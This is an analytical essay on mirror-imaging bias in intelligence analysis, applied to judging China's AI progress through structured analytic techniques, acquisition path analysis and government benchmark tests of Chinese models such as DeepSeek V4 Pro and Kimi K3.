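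Analysts who take China's applied strategy at face value run a different risk, that of missing a change of aim. Chinese researchers can work on something very close to recursive self-improvement without using the term. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work as part of AI Plus. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Qian doesn't think Chinese researchers are hiding anything. Automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and they have no reason to describe it in Silicon Valley's terms.

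A change by the government might be easier to see. ChinaTalk would expect officials or major investors to concentrate resources in a few places and speak differently about AI in public. The Five-Year Plan promises only feasibility studies for large clusters, but planners could later order construction, so the clusters are worth watching.

American talk of a race could help push China into one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. A government that hears often enough that its rival is racing may decide that it has to race too, so projecting an aim onto a rival can help make it true. Projecting a technical route doesn't have this effect, since calling the V-2 a cordite rocket could not turn it into one.

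### Mistaking plans for achievements

Criticism of American mirror imaging can lead to exaggeration, because someone who learns that China is running a different race may conclude that China is winning it. Qian warns against this mistake in a later essay for ChinaTalk, written in response to Dario Amodei's September 2026 argument that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. She asked in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

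Qian thinks people answer this question more from anxiety than from measurement. Tests have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people keep finding other reasons to believe China is about to win. She groups these reasons under the phrase "but China" and says they come from mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture. Three of the supposed advantages are inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data.

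Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. People of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, such as Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, and people who believe China has an advantage in talent point to them. DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Qian also says that Chinese companies pay about an eighth of what American ones do, though Ho's figures for junior researchers imply a smaller gap.

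China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply. Qian also notes that China generates less per person, but this argument is weak because data centres need spare capacity, and Edelman says China has more of it. Qian's main argument is stronger, that power is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, and China is short of both. Cheap electricity makes it affordable to run less efficient chips but can't replace the missing ones.

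China's vast online population and the state's collection of information about it give the country less of a data advantage than it appears to have. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the web, and Chinese companies keep their own data from one another, so their models are trained mostly on the same Western internet as American ones. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training, which uses most of that text, fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7 per cent in late 2026. Later stages of training need specialised material, and the Chinese industry that produces it is young.

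The consultancy Trivium China is less dismissive. The Chinese state holds a great deal of data that private companies can't easily get, and Trivium thinks releasing it for training could give Chinese developers a real edge. The planners have promised to build datasets for energy, health care, manufacturing and other industries. For now, this remains an ambition of the kind Qian has in mind.

The same caution applies to adoption, which many critics of the race story regard as China's strength. The figure of 70 per cent by 2027 is a target, and surveys of actual use give conflicting results. In 2024 one survey found that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. McKinsey found almost no difference in 2025, with 56 per cent in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America. Also in 2025, Microsoft estimated that 15.4 per cent of working-age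 people in China used AI, against 26.3 per cent in the United States. Chinese organisations are also slower to use cloud computing, which makes it harder for AI to spread quickly. China does lead in factory robots, but that doesn't show it is ahead in adopting AI generally.

Chinese plans can also understate what follows. Jeremy Wallace, who studies China at Johns Hopkins University, notes in DigiChina's forum that the country's clean-energy plans have tended to do so. China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 in 2025, far more than the plan for those years suggested. By contrast, the government spent only about $300 million on the AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan and divided the money among dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk's sceptic.

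## How can analysts guard against the error?

Warning people about a bias does little to remove it. In Krueger and Clement's study, students projected almost as much after an explanation and feedback as without help. Intelligence agencies instead rely on set procedures that make analysts write down their reasoning so others can question it. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that the United States made such procedures compulsory in a 2004 law, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons.

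### The standard remedies

The simplest procedure is to check key assumptions. Analysts write down their current judgment and every premise it depends on, including unstated ones. They ask why each premise must be true and keep those the judgment would fail without. For each one they keep, they work out what could make it false and how they would notice.

The judgment that American AI companies are 13 months ahead because they have 16 times as much compute assumes that the chips were counted correctly and that both sides get the same capability out of a chip. An analyst who looks for evidence of equal efficiency will find that much of it comes from American companies. That assumption may still be true, but it could be a product of mirror imaging. People can list only the assumptions they are aware of, so this procedure probably works better when someone from outside the team asks the questions.

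Another procedure, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), comes from Heuer. Mandel and colleagues list its eight steps, which are roughly these:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate every pairing from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
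5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. See whether the result would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future signs that would support or undermine them.

The CIA's analysts could have done this in August 1964, with one column for a Chinese plutonium bomb and another for a uranium bomb. The nearly finished test tower would have counted against plutonium, which they did not expect before mid-1965. The missing transformers at Lanzhou would have counted against uranium. Their conclusion would have depended on how they rated each item, but they would have had to consider both together.

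The scoring can favor a hypothesis with almost no support over one with strong support. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, while a rival hypothesis has one mild contradiction and almost no other evidence. The first scores −2 and the second −1, so the method prefers the second. It also doesn't account for how likely each hypothesis was at the start. An analyst can't enter the two-in-three chance that a rival will take the same route as the analyst's country, and has to treat it as certain, ignore it, or adjust for it by feel.

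Red teaming, in which a group plays the rival's part, is the procedure aimed most directly at mirror imaging. The American government's 2009 handbook for analysts recommends choosing people who know the rival's country and way of thinking. They write in the first person, asking what would worry them, whom they would consult and what they would order, and then draft the decisions the rival might make.

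Role-playing a rival comes close to the reasoning that Heuer criticised, "if I were the Indian Government". Its value depends on how well the players know the other side. An American who imagines himself in Beijing but keeps Washington's priorities is still mirror imaging. Team B did not role-play the Soviets, but it too set out to correct the CIA's mirror imaging, and it then assumed that Soviet planners cared most about American targets.

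For a technical question, the players can try to do the work instead of imagining it. In the mid-1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from published information. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory's specialists thought would work. The experiment was good evidence that a newcomer needed little prior knowledge to design a bomb, though making the fuel is the larger part of the effort. It was weaker evidence of which route a state would choose, because the physicists later said they had preferred an implosion bomb to a simpler design partly for the challenge.

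Appointing someone to argue against the majority takes less effort, but it may not help. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* cites a 2001 study by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, who found that a devil's advocate doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and can leave them surer of what they already believed. Colleagues who know the objector is playing a role may feel that hearing the objection is enough to deal with it. A colleague who really disagrees, like the minority who believed the Alfa submarine had a titanium hull, is harder to dismiss.

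### What the trials found

Researchers have tested ACH more than the other procedures, and the results are poor. In the main experiment, trainers at a British intelligence organisation gave 25 randomly chosen analysts half a day of instruction in the method, while another 25 from the same course got none until afterwards. The analysts were mostly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience. Mandel and colleagues published one analysis of the experiment, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel published another in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), so the two papers count as one trial.

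The task was to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40. They also knew which of the characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are independent of one another, the correct probabilities for the four tribes are 46, 31, 15 and 8 per cent.

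Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH picked the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. About six in each group would have done so by guessing. The ACH group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others and 33 for random numbers. The difference between 26 and 21 could easily be due to chance. Only three people in the ACH group took the size of the tribes into account, compared with 13 in the other group.

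The ACH group was much better at recognising which characteristics helped tell the tribes apart, but this did not lead to better answers. Many in the group also departed from the method, and only five followed step 5, which is to count just the evidence against each hypothesis. The trial therefore measures the effect of an agency teaching ACH for half a day, and can't show how well ACH would work if analysts followed it exactly.

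Later studies have not strengthened the case for ACH. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. To make the evidence more realistic, they described it in vague words and attributed some of it to unreliable informants. Participants who used ACH were no more consistent than those who used no method, and they tended to count evidence that favoured neither side as if it favoured one. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same kind of evidence in different layouts. Putting the hypotheses in rows reduced the tendency to rely only on supporting evidence, but putting them in columns, as ACH does, did not.

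Heuer designed ACH against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The trials tested that bias and the accuracy of probabilities, but not mirror imaging. Analysts who mirror image may never write down the route that their own side rejected, so step 1 is the part of ACH most likely to help them. The British trial could not measure whether it does, because the researchers named the four tribes in the question and 48 of the 50 analysts considered all of them. RAND's small review of finished intelligence reports gives some encouragement, since the minority that used structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes than the rest. But the agencies did not assign the techniques at random, and better analysts may have been more willing to use them.

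Simple arithmetic worked better than ACH in the same trial. The probabilities analysts gave to the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 in the other. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100, which cut the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and averaging groups of two or three gave most of that further gain. Part of the improvement is statistical, since averaging random numbers also reduced their error, but the ranking of the tribes improved only with the real analysts' figures.

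Averaging analysts' estimates can't remove an error they all share. If they all learned the subject from the same country's programme, their average will be as biased towards that programme as their individual estimates are.

Training in probability may help analysts avoid mirror imaging, because it teaches them to keep considering unlikely explanations and to change their minds by the right amount. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study in which analysts judged how likely two alternatives were and then chose one. Only 53 per cent consistently chose the alternative they had called more likely. After a short course in Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, 83 per cent did. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that agencies combine their structured techniques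 with forecasting methods. If analysts put numbers on their forecasts, their agency can check them later.

### Listing every route

Nuclear inspectors have a procedure for considering the different technical routes a state might take. After the discovery of Iraq's calutrons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not use civilian nuclear work to make weapons, described every known process for making weapons material. It listed the signs of each process and graded them by how strongly they point to it. The descriptions covered calutrons as well as the methods that advanced states still used.

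The agency uses this knowledge in what it calls acquisition path analysis:

1. Inspectors collect what they know about a state's nuclear materials, plants, research and industry.
2. They draw every technically plausible chain of steps by which that state could get enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb. Some chains start from declared material, and others run entirely through secret plants or imports.
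3. They estimate how long each step would take that particular state.
4. They ask what each chain would show and choose checks that would reveal it in time. Extracting plutonium releases krypton, for instance, while centrifuges need special rotors and leave traces of enriched uranium that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth.

The inspectors don't ask whether the state wants a bomb or which route a sensible government would prefer. The second question can lead to mirror imaging.

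A calculation shows how much it matters to keep an unlikely route on the list. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has a secret weapons programme. If it has one, route A is twice as likely as route B, which is all that one earlier case would justify. Sensors would catch a programme on route A 80 per cent of the time and one on route B only 10 per cent of the time, and they never raise a false alarm. If there is a programme, the chance that the sensors miss it is:

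(2/3 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.43

After the sensors find nothing, the chance that a hidden programme exists is:

(0.5 × 0.43) / (0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5) ≈ 0.30

An analyst who has ruled out route B puts the chance of a miss at 0.2 and gets a very different answer:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

The analyst has the same reports as his colleague and makes no arithmetic mistakes, but he could justify 17 per cent only if the sensors detected route B as often as route A.

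The silence also changes which route is more likely. If there is a hidden programme, the chance that it uses route B has risen from 33 to 69 per cent, because a programme on route A would probably have shown itself. An agency should therefore consider spending on route B. Raising the sensors' success rate there from 10 to 50 per cent would bring the chance of a hidden programme down to 23 per cent, the same as a perfect sensor for route A would achieve.

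Nobody seems to have tested acquisition path analysis in a controlled trial, and it has obvious weaknesses. Its list contains only known processes, so analysts could miss a new one. They must also judge how long each step would take a particular state, and contempt for that state or their own country's schedule can again bias the estimate. In 1964 the CIA's analysts knew about the Lanzhou plant but misjudged how soon it could produce weapons-grade uranium. A list of routes helps more when analysts forget or dismiss a route than when they misjudge how quickly a state could complete it.

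People also tend to give each item on a list too much probability, as the analysts did with the tribes. An analyst who lists six routes to a bomb should check that their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Otherwise, the length of the list will make a programme look more likely than it is.

### The routes to advanced AI

The same questions apply to Chinese AI. The table lists four ways Chinese companies could advance or benefit from AI, and what each would show.

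| Route | Signs to expect | Who could see them | What a count of compute would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Large chip orders, new data centres and power lines, long rentals abroad | Chipmakers, customs officers, data-centre owners, analysts of satellite photographs | Smuggled or secretly ordered chips, and how many chips serve customers instead of training models |
| Efficient training | Papers on new model designs, strong models with little disclosed compute | Researchers who read Chinese papers and take open-weight models apart | The gain itself, since capability rises while the number of chips stays the same |
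| Distillation | Huge numbers of similar questions from linked accounts, models whose strengths resemble those of one American model | American AI companies, and agencies they share records with | Work that the American company did on its own chips |
| Wide deployment | Sales and usage figures, AI in factories and clinics, industrial datasets | Customers, trade statisticians, people working in China | Models that run on customers' own computers, and whether anyone finds them useful |

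Counting chips is a good way to detect scaling but not the other routes, much as a krypton monitor can detect plutonium work but not enrichment. Analysts who see few chips and conclude that China can't be near the frontier repeat the mistake of the analyst who ruled out route B. Most traces of distillation are in the records of a handful of American companies, so an analyst should not count the companies' complaints and the American agencies' accusations of September 2026 as separate pieces of evidence unless the agencies had their own sources. Karvetski and Mandel report that people using ACH tend to score two pieces of evidence as independent even when one always accompanies the other.

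A company can take several of these routes at once, unlike a country making its first bomb. DeepSeek has designed efficient models, distilled its own large ones, and wanted more chips throughout. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much each route contributes, which is harder than choosing between them.

### Testing the models themselves

Analysts can avoid some of this difficulty by testing what the rival has made. They can measure how well an AI model writes software without guessing whether its developer used 100,000 chips, a clever method or the outputs of another company's model. Similarly, the laboratories that analysed fallout from China's 1964 nuclear test could detect uranium without guessing which plant had made it.

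The American government tests rivals' models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind.

CAISI combines the benchmarks in much the same way as Epoch AI does for its index. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and looks for the values that best fit the results, assuming that:

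chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then puts ability on a scale where each 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high, so it should solve 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. To get a lag in months, CAISI finds the American model that the Chinese one matches, here GPT-5 from August 2025, and counts from its release.

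The size of the gap depended heavily on the test, as some of CAISI's scores show.

| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
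| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME (school competition maths) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |

Developers can tune a model to a benchmark by training it on similar problems, and public questions can end up in its training data by accident. This would explain why DeepSeek's model did so much worse on tests it could not have seen. But it also did badly on the public security test, and the tests where it came close are ones on which every strong model scores well. So some of the difference may come from how hard the tests are. To avoid choosing tests that suit a conclusion, CAISI selects them before it sees the results.

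CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern in that model, which was released in June 2026. It reports that Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to an American model from about six months earlier.

Because Z.ai had published the model's parameters, CAISI could run the model on its own servers. It also repeated some of Z.ai's tests and got the same results, which makes it unlikely that a faulty set-up explains the low scores. Set-up does affect scores, though: the model's maths scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without an instruction that Z.ai recommends for maths questions.

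The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its release in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that gave models 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in about 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

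The institutes also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

These results are preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on one benchmark, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run. The institutes had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Even so, Kimi K3 was four to six months behind on most general measures but much weaker at cyber work, a skill that governments care about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US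 models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if American companies' safeguards leave little cyber work to copy, but Moonshot may also have put its effort elsewhere, and the test results don't establish the cause.

### What the tests leave out

Analysts can also fall into mirror imaging when they choose what to test, by assuming that a rival shares their own side's aims. CAISI tests computer security, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, the fields American frontier companies work on hardest. A Chinese company that mainly wanted a cheap model for factories could build one and still score badly. CAISI partly allows for this by comparing costs. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and up to 41 per cent more expensive on the others. In an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's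 models, CAISI also considered how widely people were using them.

Different ways of adding up test results can give nearly opposite impressions. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3 per cent, comparing DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench leaderboard, with Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). In late November Tom's Hardware reported a gap of 28 per cent on Artificial Analysis's index, where the best Chinese model had 47 points and the best American one 65. Newer American models and a change in the index account for some of the difference. But a percentage gap on a leaderboard is a poor measure of a lead in time, because two models may be months apart and still both score above 80 on a test that has become too easy.

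Testing also covers only the models that people outside the company can reach. If both sides keep new models private for a while, the gap between their laboratories is:

true lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

The ChinaTalk writer adds two months for American delay, which turns a measured lag of seven months into nine. If Chinese companies also held their models back for four months, the lag would be five. If Beijing limited exports of the best Chinese models, foreign testers would see only older or weaker ones and would have to go back to judging the rest from chip counts, research papers and the records of American companies.
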